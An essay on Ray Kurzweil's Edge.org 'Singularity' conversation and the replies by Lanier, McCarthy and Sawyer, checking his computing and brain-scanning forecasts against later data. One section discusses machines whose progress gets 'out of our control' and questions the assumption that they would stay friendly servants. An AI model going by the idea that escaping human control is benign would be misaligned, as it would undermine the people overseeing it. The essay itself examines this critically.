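# Ray Kurzweil on Edge.org: the "Singularity" conversation, the replies to it, and his answers to the annual questions

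## The conversation "The Singularity" and its argument

Between 2001 and 2007 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued on the website Edge.org that technology accelerates exponentially, that machines will match human intelligence around 2030, and that people will merge with them. He made the case mainly in a conversation titled "The Singularity", his word for a time before about 2050 when change becomes so fast that it looks like a break in human history. By then he had led the development of the first software to read print in any typeface and of a machine that read books aloud to blind people, founded and sold four artificial intelligence companies, and received the National Medal of Technology from President Clinton in 1999.

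John Brockman, a New York literary agent, created Edge. Since 1997 it has published scientists and other empirical thinkers who write for the public about who and what people are, a group Brockman calls the "third culture". Contributors answer one another's pieces in the Reality Club, the site's section for replies, and every year from 1998 to 2018 Brockman asked all of them a single question. Kurzweil wrote pieces, replies and answers to the annual questions.

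*The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001) is dated 24 March 2001, but it was probably published a year later. The replies by the broadcaster Forrest Sawyer and the computer scientist John McCarthy are dated 25 March 2002, and the heading above them gives the same date for the conversation (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002, in *The Reality Club*). The site's old indexes support the heading's date. Edge (2001) lists nothing by Kurzweil for March 2001, while Edge (2002) lists a piece by him for 25 March 2002, though under the title and blurb of a different talk. The page lacks an edition number, which would settle the question, since a March 2002 piece would fall between number 96 (Edge's *The World Question Center 2002*, January 2002) and number 107 (Kurzweil's *The Intelligent Universe*, November 2002). Kurzweil gives his age in the conversation as 53, which he was from February 2001 to February 2002. Most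 likely he spoke during those twelve months, the text went online on 25 March 2002, and somebody later typed the wrong year into the archive.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument starts from the problem that the world has changed by the time an inventor finishes a product. He thinks most inventors fail because the market isn't ready for their device, even though it works. He compares inventing to surfing, where one has to catch the wave at the right moment. So he began to collect data on how fast computers, communications, genetic scanning and miniaturization improve, and the forecasting grew into a project of its own.

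He calls the pattern he found the law of accelerating returns. Evolutionary processes speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. The first cells and DNA took billions of years. Once DNA gave evolution a way to keep records, the Cambrian explosion, in which most of the main animal body plans appeared, took only tens of millions of years. Homo sapiens carried the process into technology, where it runs faster. Early computer designers drew their machines with pen and paper, and their successors use computers to lay out far more complicated ones in days. Kurzweil (2004) submitted this law, in *Kurzweil's Law*, when Edge (2004) asked "What's your law?" as its annual question. He wrote there that evolution works by indirection, in that it created humans, who created technology and now use it to create the next generation of technology.

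Kurzweil says the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century will hold 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He evidently counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, so the ten decades hold 20, 40, 80 years and so on up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) over a hundred years, about 14,800. His other figures fit the first method. He expects the 25 years after 2001 to bring four times the progress of the 20th century, which he puts at 25 years' worth, or 100 years in all. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a San Francisco talk, Kurzweil (2005) gave 10,000 years of progress for the next ninety years.

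| Period | Kurzweil's figure | Each decade at its closing rate | Smooth growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 25 years | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Next 90 years | 10,000 | 10,220 | 7,370 |
| Next 100 years | 20,000 | 20,460 | 14,800 |

The difference between the two ways of counting is small beside the size of the claim. The trouble lies with the unit. Anyone can count transistors, but nobody has a count of progress, and Kurzweil offers no measure by which one decade's progress comes to twice that of the decade before. What he has is a list of milestones with shrinking gaps between them, and such a list depends on who draws it up. (McCarthy drew up another and concluded that progress had slowed.)

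### Five paradigms of computing, and a sixth

In computing, the law has real data to support it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay from that January, plots 49 machines of the 20th century by price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. The machines fall into five paradigms, or technical methods. Electromechanical calculators tabulated the 1890 US census, relay machines helped to break German codes, a vacuum-tube computer predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS, transistor machines served the first space launches, and integrated circuits followed. Each paradigm follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors were available to replace them.

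Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals, therefore describes only the fifth paradigm. In Kurzweil's version, the number doubles every two years and the transistors also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples every two years, or doubles every year. By his count, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, so the growth rate itself was rising.

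Exponential growth usually runs into a wall, as rabbits in Australia do when the food gives out. Kurzweil's reply is that an evolutionary process feeds on its own results, which don't give out, and he backs this with a small model. Call the computing power that a fixed sum buys V, and the world's knowledge of how to build computers W. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Both then grow exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, knowledge piles up faster still and the result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. (The solution he prints has t² in the exponent, which is slower than that, but the curve he fits to the 49 machines is a true double exponential.)

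The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that V keeps pace with W. If each improvement takes more knowledge than the last, so that V grows only as, say, the square root of W, the acceleration disappears and the equations give ordinary exponential growth, even if spending rises exponentially.

Kurzweil said in the conversation that Moore's law would last about twelve more years, and in the essay that it would end by 2019 at the latest. He expected the next paradigm, the sixth, to be massively parallel computing in three dimensions, modeled on the brain, whose hundred trillion connections all work at once, though each is ten million times slower than electronics. He named carbon nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon, and optical, DNA and quantum computing as candidates.

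Kurzweil was right about parallel computing. Graphics processors and similar chips, which do thousands of calculations at once, have taken over heavy computation, but they do it on flat silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, attributes the gains to rising transistor counts and other advances in chipmaking, designs specialized for AI, and shorter number formats. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chip of 2025, for example, does about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ on 16-bit ones, about thirty times as many. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but the circuits that do the arithmetic still lie in a plane. None of the more exotic candidates has replaced them, so the fifth paradigm has continued past both dates he gave for its end.

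### A brain for $1,000

Kurzweil estimates the capacity of the human brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In the conversation, he expects $1,000 to buy this much computing in about twenty years. In the essay, he writes "around the year 2023", and the curve he fitted to his 49 machines reaches that level at the end of that year.

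To check the forecast, one must decide what counts as a calculation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, but cautions that AI training mostly uses shorter ones and so runs faster. Epoch AI avoids this problem by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs by the number of bits in each. On that measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought roughly 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about 1/230 of the forecast.

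Using eight-bit numbers would halve the gap, and adjusting for inflation since 2001 would nearly halve it again. But the figures are theoretical peaks for a bare chip, without the rest of the computer, so the real gap is wider. Overall, his forecast was off by a factor of about a hundred. His forecast for supercomputers was much closer. He expected one to reach the capacity of a brain by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012.

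The forecast missed because computing power per dollar grew more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Doubling every year for twenty years multiplies a quantity by a million. In an earlier study of graphics processors, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years, which multiplies it by about 280 over the same period. Epoch AI puts the doubling time from 2023 to 2025 at 1.7 years, with hardly any improvement until mid-2024 and then growth at about Kurzweil's yearly pace as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation took over. Spending on these chips rose about sixteenfold in those three years. In Kurzweil's model, more spending should raise the growth rate, and perhaps it did, but his curve has a doubling time of eleven months by 2023. At 1.7 years per doubling, $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations per second around 2039.

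In the same essay, Kurzweil mentions a speculation, by the roboticist Hans Moravec among others, that an efficient simulation needs about a thousand times less computation than the neurons it imitates. By that estimate, 2 × 10¹³ would be enough, and $1,000 bought that much by early 2023, on schedule. But he based his published date on the full figure. He also said that an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift the dates by only a few years. That is true only if computing power doubles every year or faster; at the rates Epoch AI measured, a thousandfold increase takes 17 to 25 years. He grants that hardware is only half the claim, because a fast machine without the right software is an "extremely fast calculator".

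### When the machines overtake the species

Kurzweil then estimates that ten billion human minds (more than the world's population at the time) together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and he expects that figure to be much the same in fifty years. He puts machine intelligence in 2001 at about 10²⁰, a million times less. But it is growing exponentially, and he expects it to overtake human intelligence "around 2030".

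By Kurzweil's own growth rate, it should come sooner than 2030. In his November 2002 talk on Edge, *The Intelligent Universe*, he says price-performance doubles in less than a year, which is at least a thousandfold per decade. At that rate, a millionfold gap closes in twenty years, around 2021, and sooner if people also buy more computers. A date of 2030 requires a doubling time of seventeen months. He doesn't explain the slower pace, though he may have been cautious or just chosen a round number.

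His starting figure of 10²⁰ calculations per second in 2001 is also doubtful. His fitted curve gives about 4.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 that year, so reaching the total would take about 22 billion thousand-dollar computers. He estimates in the essay that the simple calculations of a neural network cost at least a hundred times less than ordinary ones. That lowers the number to a believable 220 million, but it assumes circuits that hardly any computers had in 2001.

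Epoch AI's quarterly spending and performance figures imply that the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 can perform about 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second in total, roughly one five-thousandth of Kurzweil's figure for humanity. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of newly sold capacity at about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the total will reach 10²⁶ around 2035. The estimate leaves out phones, ordinary computers and older chips, and nobody knows whether such growth can last another nine years. Still, Kurzweil's crossover date has held up better than his starting figure warranted, because the world has spent far more on computing hardware than its falling price alone would suggest.

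### Nanobots, merger and the Singularity

Kurzweil mainly wants to use all this computing to enhance people. He points out that some patients already have cochlear implants for deafness or brain electrodes for Parkinson's disease. He overstates the second example by saying that the implant replaces dead cortical neurons. It sends pulses into structures deep in the brain and doesn't replace any neurons. The next step, he says, will not need surgery. Billions of robots the size of blood cells, which he calls nanobots, will travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with nearby neurons.

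He describes two uses for the nanobots. They could block the signals from a person's senses and substitute those of a virtual world, where people could meet, do business or have sex, as themselves or as somebody else. They could also link the brain to nonbiological intelligence at billions of points, giving a person a million times the brain's present hundred trillion connections. In the conversation he says that animal experiments have already shown the "basic feasibility" of this, but he names none. In the essay he predicts that nanobots will be viable by 2030. As of December 2026, nothing in use comes close, and doctors still put in brain implants one patient at a time.

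Kurzweil argues that these trends eventually lead to the Singularity, which he places "right before the middle of the 21st century". He borrows the word from physics, where a singularity is a point of infinite density and an event horizon hides what lies beyond. He uses it figuratively, and says in the essay that growth rates stay finite and that the rupture exists only for minds with present human limits. Other writers had used the word before him, including the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 tied it to the arrival of entities more intelligent than humans. Vinge thought nobody could see past that point, but Kurzweil thinks people can say a good deal about it.

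Kurzweil's dates fit poorly with his description of the Singularity. He imagines scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and a million times faster, who make a century of progress in an hour. Yet his curve for computing rises smoothly from one human brain per $1,000 in 2023 to the whole human race per $1,000 in 2049, as though such scientists would make no difference to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticized this. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, reports a debate with Vinge in which Kurzweil forecast superhuman AI for 2029 and a Singularity that would start to outpace human understanding only in 2040. When Yudkowsky asked on another occasion why AIs that think a million times faster wouldn't speed up technology, Kurzweil answered that they were one more reason to expect Moore's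 law to continue. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's Singularity was just the ordinary progress of technology under another name. That is a fair reading of the curves but less fair to the essay, which does discuss machines that improve themselves, though it leaves them out of the equations.

A person who replaces more and more of their brain with machinery may wonder whether they are still the same person. Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern. The matter in his body changes within a year or so, but its arrangement persists, just as the ripple behind a rock in a stream keeps its shape while the water runs through it. He doesn't develop this answer further in the conversation.

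Kurzweil questions the idea himself in the essay. He imagines somebody scanning his brain while he sleeps, building a new Ray from the scan, and then telling the old one that his brain is no longer needed. The copy has the pattern, but the old Ray would still object, because he is still there. Kurzweil then imagines his brain being replaced a little at a time. His friends agree at every step that he is the same man, but the end result is exactly what scanning him and then disposing of the original would have produced. Gradual replacement therefore looks like a slow death that nobody notices. But ordinary metabolism also replaces him bit by bit, and nobody calls that dying. Kurzweil doesn't resolve the matter, which leaves a gap in the case for merger, since the people who merge would most want to know whether they would survive it.

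### The "transcendent servants"

Kurzweil expects some people to refuse the nanobots, and says the Singularity will hardly be visible to them. Machines will look like their "transcendent servants", friendly and attentive to every material and emotional need. He predicts that by 2030 nearly all the value of a product will lie in information, and nanotechnology will make almost any physical object from the right software. Meeting people's needs will therefore take a tiny fraction of the machines' mental output, and biological humanity won't notice what the machines do with the rest.

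Kurzweil gives no reason in the conversation why the machines would be friendly. His point that looking after people would take few resources shows only that the machines could do it, not that they would want to. He comes a little closer to giving a reason in the essay, where he speaks of a "revered biological legacy" and argues that the new intelligence will derive from human designs and continue to represent human civilization. But deriving from human designs doesn't guarantee that the machines will care about people, and in the same essay he says that progress will "literally get out of our control". Yudkowsky saw this as the central issue. He said that Kurzweil took a good outcome as part of the forecast and treated any suggestion that it depended on what people did as a weakness in his argument. Yudkowsky had a rival program to promote, and his account of their exchanges is one-sided,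 but nothing in the conversation contradicts him on this point.

In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil takes the danger more seriously. He discusses research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, but presents it as unfinished and not guaranteed to work. His main answer is still that humans will merge with AI. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he has long contrasted this with the picture of AI as an external threat. The prospect of merging may reassure people who plan to join the machines, but it gives people who stay biological no reason to expect the machines to be friendly servants.

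## The exchange with Jaron Lanier over trends, software and consciousness

By the time Edge published Kurzweil's conversation, Jaron Lanier had already attacked its main ideas on the same site. Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, coined the term "virtual reality" and founded the first company that tried to build it. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, opposed a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". The essay went online that September, although Edge's archive dates it 10 November. (McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, was quoting replies to it on a mailing list by 22 October.)

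Lanier lists six of these beliefs. The first three are that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing but such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. The next two are that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and that Moore's law will improve the quality of computing as well as its quantity. The last is that computers will therefore overwhelm humanity, perhaps around 2020. Kurzweil is only one of his targets, and Harvey Blume, reviewing the manifesto in The American Prospect, names the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett as the chief ones.

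Lanier and Kurzweil then happened to speak one after the other at an event in Atlanta. On 20 November, Lanier (2000) responded to Kurzweil's talk in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*. Kurzweil (2001) answered both of Lanier's pieces in *One Half of an Argument* on 29 July. Lanier was criticizing Kurzweil's slides and wider thesis, not the Edge conversation, which came later. Kurzweil complained that Lanier had picked up only half of the talk and had its dates wrong. Kurzweil expected the hardware for human-level intelligence by 2020, the software around 2030 and the Singularity in 2040 or 2050.

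### Curves that stop

In Atlanta, Kurzweil showed a series of exponential curves and called them a "countdown" to the Singularity. One of them ran from the Cambrian explosion to modern technology, as if these were events of the same kind. Lanier suspected him of "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit. He wrote that an opponent of NASA could start with Sputnik, go on to Apollo and the space shuttle, end with the recent failures on Mars, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier also plotted a curve from his own childhood, in which the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights, gay rights and animal rights came faster and faster and seemed to be heading for a moral singularity in about 1969, when he was nine.

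Kurzweil answers that the curves become clearer as he adds more points, and asks whether Lanier knows of a calculator from 1901 that beats a computer from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, since anybody can add a machine to the chart. But it doesn't help his list of milestones in the history of life, and he doesn't defend how he chose them.

A trend can end even if the data behind it are accurate. Lanier's example is the dinosaurs, which grew ever larger in an evolutionary arms race. He says a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted descendants that could stand on their toes and touch the moon. Kurzweil replies that a larger body may or may not help an animal, while cheaper computation always helps its users. That explains why people keep trying to improve computers, but it doesn't show that they will succeed, because a physical limit holds no matter how useful it would be to pass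 it.

Kurzweil answers the problem of limits by pointing to the successive S-curves of computing's five paradigms. As each paradigm levels off, he says, the pressure to find a replacement grows.

A cascade like this produces steady exponential growth only under certain conditions. If each paradigm has a ceiling a hundred times higher than the last and a new one takes over every twenty years, computing power doubles about every three years. If the next paradigm takes forty years to arrive, or if its ceiling is only ten times higher, the doubling time stretches to six years. If no replacement exists, growth ends. The shape of the earlier S-curves doesn't determine these numbers, and four successful transitions don't guarantee a fifth, however much pressure engineers are under to find one.

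Kurzweil himself admits that transportation is at the top of its S-curve, and explains that communication now meets many of the needs that people used to travel for. This may be partly true, but it weakens his case. If he counts technologies that improve as confirmation and explains those that stall by saying people wanted something else, his theory can't predict which technologies will keep improving.

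A few years later, he gave a better account of what a trend can prove. In September 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that a chart of major inventions in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* stopped about thirty years before the present, and he extended it. The extended line implied that epoch-making inventions should by then be arriving about once a week. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the Singularity arriving then.

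This follows from the chart's axes, which plot the gap between events against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales. A straight line at the slope Kurzweil found means, roughly, that the gap is proportional to how long ago the events happened. The gap therefore shrinks to zero as events approach the present, whichever year is chosen as the present.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that one cannot validly extend such a chart, and said that it shows only that change accelerated in the past. He wrote that a trend can be extended if it forms a straight line on a chart with a linear time axis and a logarithmic second axis, but only after checking that technologies exist to continue the growth and that they won't reach a limit.

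This rule is sensible, but accepting it means conceding much of what Lanier said, because a chart can't predict when something will happen if it can't be extended. For computing, the forecast then has to rest mainly on a survey of what engineers might build next, which Kurzweil had at least attempted, rather than on the old curve. His survey was wrong about the sixth paradigm, since flat chips lasted longer than he predicted, but it was the right sort of evidence.

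Lanier's other example is a 1966 forecast in *Time* magazine that by 2000 nobody in America would have to work for a living, and every citizen would receive a stipend of $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 money. Lanier points out that productivity did keep growing exponentially, but the forecast still failed, and he suggests population growth, unequal wealth and the work ethic among the causes. Kurzweil answers that one wrong forecast doesn't discredit all discussion of trends. He's right, but Lanier's point is that a trend can continue for decades without producing what people expected from it. Kurzweil expects computing power to lead to intelligence, so he needs an argument for that step too.

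### Better machines, worse programs

Lanier thinks the step fails at software. He describes a "reverse Moore's Law", by which programs grow slower and more bloated as processors improve. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster, but the same job now took all night.

Lanier gives several reasons. Many computing tasks take more than twice as long when the data doubles. Comparing every file with every other, for instance, takes four times as long for twice as many files. Disk capacity grows faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, which creates bottlenecks. New programs must work with old ones written for other purposes, and a small mismatch can crash the whole system. Lanier calls this brittleness, and says software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". He foresees a "planet of helpdesks",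 where almost everyone alive is busy looking after the computers.

Kurzweil invites Lanier to try a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He says programs respond slowly because users keep demanding more from them. He adds that software for landing airplanes or monitoring patients rarely fails. In 1985, a $5,000 speech recognition program had a 1,000-word vocabulary, needed three hours of training and couldn't follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program had a 100,000-word vocabulary, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech.

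Kurzweil also estimates that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years. He says three or four people at his company now do in a few months what took a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier. If four people now do in three months what took twelve people a year, productivity has risen twelvefold, doubling about every seven years. That is close to his estimate, but the evidence is only his recollection of his own teams.

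Even if the estimate is correct, it supports Lanier more than Kurzweil. Between 2001 and 2030, programmers' productivity would rise about 28-fold, while hardware that doubles every year would improve about 500 million-fold. Kurzweil has shown that software isn't getting worse, which refutes the reverse Moore's law as a general claim. But he also agrees that software lags far behind hardware, and programmers who are 28 times as productive won't necessarily know how to write a mind.

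Kurzweil's main answer is that people won't have to write the software line by line. His specialty is pattern recognition, and he uses what he calls self-organizing methods, such as neural networks, which adjust themselves to examples instead of following explicit rules. These can become very complex without becoming brittle. The historian George Dyson made a related point in a Reality Club reply that McCarty quotes. Dyson praised "lousy code" because a digital world full of errors would have to develop the tolerance for faults that living things have.

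Kurzweil answers the problem of tasks whose computation grows faster than the data by pointing to the brain, which works in real time despite its slow connections. This is a strong reply because it proves that some method of thinking works with slow parts, though it doesn't identify the method.

Much of their disagreement about inequality also depends on software. Lanier fears that the rich will buy near-immortality and become something like a separate species. Kurzweil answers that falling prices will soon make such technologies almost free. But Lanier has said that treatments will be cheap only if information technology gets much better, and expensive if software stays as bad as it is, so Kurzweil can't meet his objection by citing falling hardware prices alone.

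### A brain in 23 million bytes

Kurzweil proposes to get the missing methods from the brain. He says the speed, cost and bandwidth of brain scanning improve twofold every year, and calls it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, or by 2031. In 2006 he expected researchers to work out the regions' principles of operation by about 2026. His best example is the work of Lloyd Watts, who modeled more than a dozen regions that process sound. When Watts used these models to process sound before it reached a speech recognition system, the system could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems couldn't do.

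Kurzweil uses the size of the genome to argue that the rest of the brain is manageable. Human DNA holds about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetition, and one sequence occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Without the redundancy, he says, about 23 million bytes remain, less than Microsoft Word takes up.

The brain has a hundred trillion connections, and naming the neuron at the far end of each one takes about 4.6 bytes. The full list would take about 460 trillion bytes, 20 million times the size of the compressed genome, so the genome can't contain a wiring diagram. Kurzweil concludes that it contains a set of processes, which start out with much randomness and then organize themselves as the person interacts with the world.

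So far, the argument is sound, and it answers people who think a brain must need trillions of lines of hand-written code. Kurzweil has revised the number several times (30 to 100 million bytes in 2006, about 50 million in 2010), but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact size. The problem is that he goes on to infer that people can work out the design because it is short. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him calling the compressed genome "a level of complexity we can handle".

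A short specification can be extremely hard to recover from its results. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, yet someone with a whole disk of data encrypted with it can't in practice work out the key. Similarly, a small genome doesn't imply that scientists can infer the principles by which a brain works from examining a grown one. The principles may be simple, or there may be thousands of them that interact in ways nobody can follow.

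The count of 23 million bytes also leaves out the cells that read the genome and their surroundings, without which the genome builds nothing. A recipe can likewise be short because the cook already knows how to beat an egg. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers makes a similar objection, describing the genome as a collection of molecular tools that make cells respond to one another and to a complex environment.

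Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to decode the brain from DNA, and had used the genome only to estimate how complex the design is. The NESS (2010), a skeptics' blog, accepts that both men agree on the first point. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that development keeps adding information to what the genome provides. Kurzweil had written much the same to Lanier in 2001, crediting chance and experience with adding the information. He can fairly add that engineers needn't copy this information if a machine can learn its own. But then the genome argument supports building machines that learn, and does little to support reverse-engineering the brain.

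### Neurons and the circle of empathy

Lanier's third disagreement with Kurzweil is about what deserves moral concern. He imagines each person drawing a "circle of empathy" around the beings whose needs and rights count. He says that where to draw the circle is ultimately a matter of faith, and he chooses to leave computers outside it.

Lanier also has practical reasons. A machine passes the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed if a judge can't tell it from a human. Lanier notes that this could also happen because the human has become more like a machine. People already borrow money they don't need to improve the credit ratings that software computes for them. He thinks people who believe in intelligent machines are more willing to put up with bad ones. Kurzweil treats this as a claim about an annual Turing test contest and objects, accurately, that the contest allows only narrow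 topics, but his objection doesn't address Lanier's worry that people are becoming more like machines.

Kurzweil and Lanier agree about consciousness more than their tone suggests. Kurzweil rejects the view that subjective experience is an illusion, and calls consciousness the most important question about what exists. He also holds that no instrument could ever detect it. Scientists can match brain activity to what people report, but any device meant to detect experience in another being would have philosophical assumptions built into it.

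Kurzweil then asks whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle. Computers can already imitate a neuron, or a sizable cluster of them, in great detail, so he sees no stable place for Lanier to draw the line. He repeats the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark in the Reality Club that Lanier "turns out to be a closet Searlean". The philosopher John Searle had imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Kurzweil thinks Searle and Lanier both assume what they ought to prove.

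Lanier does assume it, but he says so openly by calling his choice a matter of faith. Kurzweil's question about neurons doesn't force him to change that choice. A copy that behaves like the original shows that the behavior has survived, and Kurzweil has just explained that behavior can't settle whether anybody is experiencing anything. A gradual series of steps from neurons to computers also doesn't prove that the two ends are alike, just as day and night differ even though no sharp line separates them. The factual premise was also stated too confidently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still describes the question of which biological details a faithful copy needs as unresolved.

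However, the question exposes a gap in Lanier's position. If a machine reproduced a whole human brain and begged its owner not to switch it off, Lanier would have no principle for refusing its plea, only his prior choice. Neither he nor Kurzweil has a test that the other would have to accept.

### What became of the plan to copy the brain

The year 2026 has nearly ended without the several hundred working models Kurzweil predicted in his forecast about the brain. The largest complete brain map, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the map, which took a ten-year partnership and covers the brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many, and Januszewski and Jain write that mapping or modeling it remains out of reach.

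Much of the cost comes from people checking what the software has traced. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for checking a map of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, the same work on a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

A wiring map also leaves most of the problem unsolved. It records which neurons connect but not how strongly they respond or what chemical signals alter them, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can't yet infer a circuit's function from its structure. Nobody has recorded every signal from at least nine-tenths of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Computers are no longer the main obstacle, because researchers have run simplified simulations at close to the scale of a human brain. They lack the data to put into them. According to *State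 of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Kurzweil's yearly doubling would mean a thousandfold increase per decade. The gap is very large, though the comparison is loose because he was speaking specifically of human brain scanners.

Kurzweil wanted engineers to reproduce the methods of each brain region in whatever form ran most efficiently. He never said they must copy every neuron, so his goal is easier than full emulation, and it may still be met. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, reports estimates of three to eight years for emulating a whole fruit fly or young zebrafish brain, and probably a few decades for a human one. In 2001 Kurzweil set a deadline of 2031, which is still five years away, but little in the field today suggests that researchers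 will meet it.

Artificial intelligence advanced without them. Its leading systems are large neural networks, which start with random settings and adjust them over an enormous number of examples to improve their predictions. In 2015 Brooks wrote in an Edge answer, excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, that the new learning systems relied on massive computing power and on data sets that hadn't existed before. Their artificial neurons are loosely inspired by biology, but their abilities come from training, not brain scans. Schons told the Allen Institute that language models reproduce some human behavior without using the brain's architecture.

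Kurzweil deserves credit here, because neural networks were the first of the self-organizing methods he listed for Lanier, and he said that reverse engineering wasn't the only route. He was wrong, though, to call the brain the resource for learning how to program intelligence, since the mass of text and pictures that people had produced turned out to be more useful. The form of his genome argument also holds up surprisingly well for these systems, because a fairly short training program produces a vast and intricate network. But the engineers know every line of that program and still can't fully explain what the network does. The argument overlooks this difficulty when it treats a short design as an understandable one.

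Lanier's prediction has held up less well. He doubted that a neural network could grow large and fast enough to reach "a moment of insight" and rewrite its own operating system, because in every example he knew, the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much. Neural networks now write working software, using the statistical methods he said ordinary programs lacked. His complaint that AI researchers had stopped caring how their creations work has held up better, as has his interest in the people behind the machines. In a later Edge conversation, he objected that translators and others supply the data AI depends on, while the owners of the computers collect the profits.

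AI has helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI. Kurzweil expected the reverse, that maps of the brain would teach engineers how to build intelligent machines. Januszewski, Jain and their colleagues used neural networks to trace the neurons for the fruit fly map.

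## John McCarthy and Forrest Sawyer on dates, progress and destiny

In his March 2002 reply to Kurzweil's conversation, McCarthy agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he thought nobody could say when. Sawyer objected to the claim that this was humanity's destiny. Edge also lists an answer from Kurzweil to McCarthy, but the Reality Club page contains only the two replies. Kurzweil addressed similar objections in other writings of the time.

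### The missing ideas

McCarthy was one of the founders of AI research. The science writer Matt Ridley credits him with coining the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 and inventing the programming language LISP in 1958, and remembers him as an admirer of technological progress. In his reply to Kurzweil, McCarthy says he expects human-level AI to revolutionize society, in more complicated ways than anyone has worked out. But he says it needs "fundamental conceptual advances", which might take five years or 500, though he doubts they will take 500.

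McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, recalled that his research program had looked difficult when he proposed it in 1958, so he had always expected AI to be a hard scientific problem. The program was to give machines common sense by writing facts about the world in logic. In lecture slides, McCarthy explains that this takes methods beyond those that worked for mathematics. One is nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Somebody who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, then drops the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Adding a premise to a mathematical proof never overturns its conclusion. Another difficulty is vagueness. A machine should know that killing a chicken reduces the chicken's welfare, even though nobody can say exactly what that welfare is.

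In his July 2001 reply to Lanier, Kurzweil called this kind of caution "engineer's pessimism", by which he meant that people are so absorbed in today's difficulties that they underestimate where their field is going. His example is the plan, announced in 1985, to read the whole human genome in 15 years. Biochemists had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it and expected the rest to take centuries. But if the speed doubles every year, the share completed after n years is (2^n − 1)/10,000, and the work ends in the fourteenth year.

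The biochemists were wrong, but their problem was different from McCarthy's. They already knew how to read DNA and only had to do it faster, while McCarthy thought that nobody yet knew what to speed up. Nobody can measure how close a missing idea is to being found, so there is no progress to plot. Kurzweil hoped to avoid this problem by copying the brain's methods, which would replace the search for ideas with scanning and modeling.

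McCarthy also complained that Kurzweil was making "cheerleading predictions" while doing nothing to solve the technical problems. This was a little unfair, since Kurzweil had built pattern recognition systems for most of his life, and it has no bearing on whether the predictions were right. Kurzweil later went to work for a leading AI company, Google. In an October 2024 interview, transcribed in the online collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls that he joined after asking Google's Larry Page to invest in a company he had started two weeks earlier, which Page bought instead.

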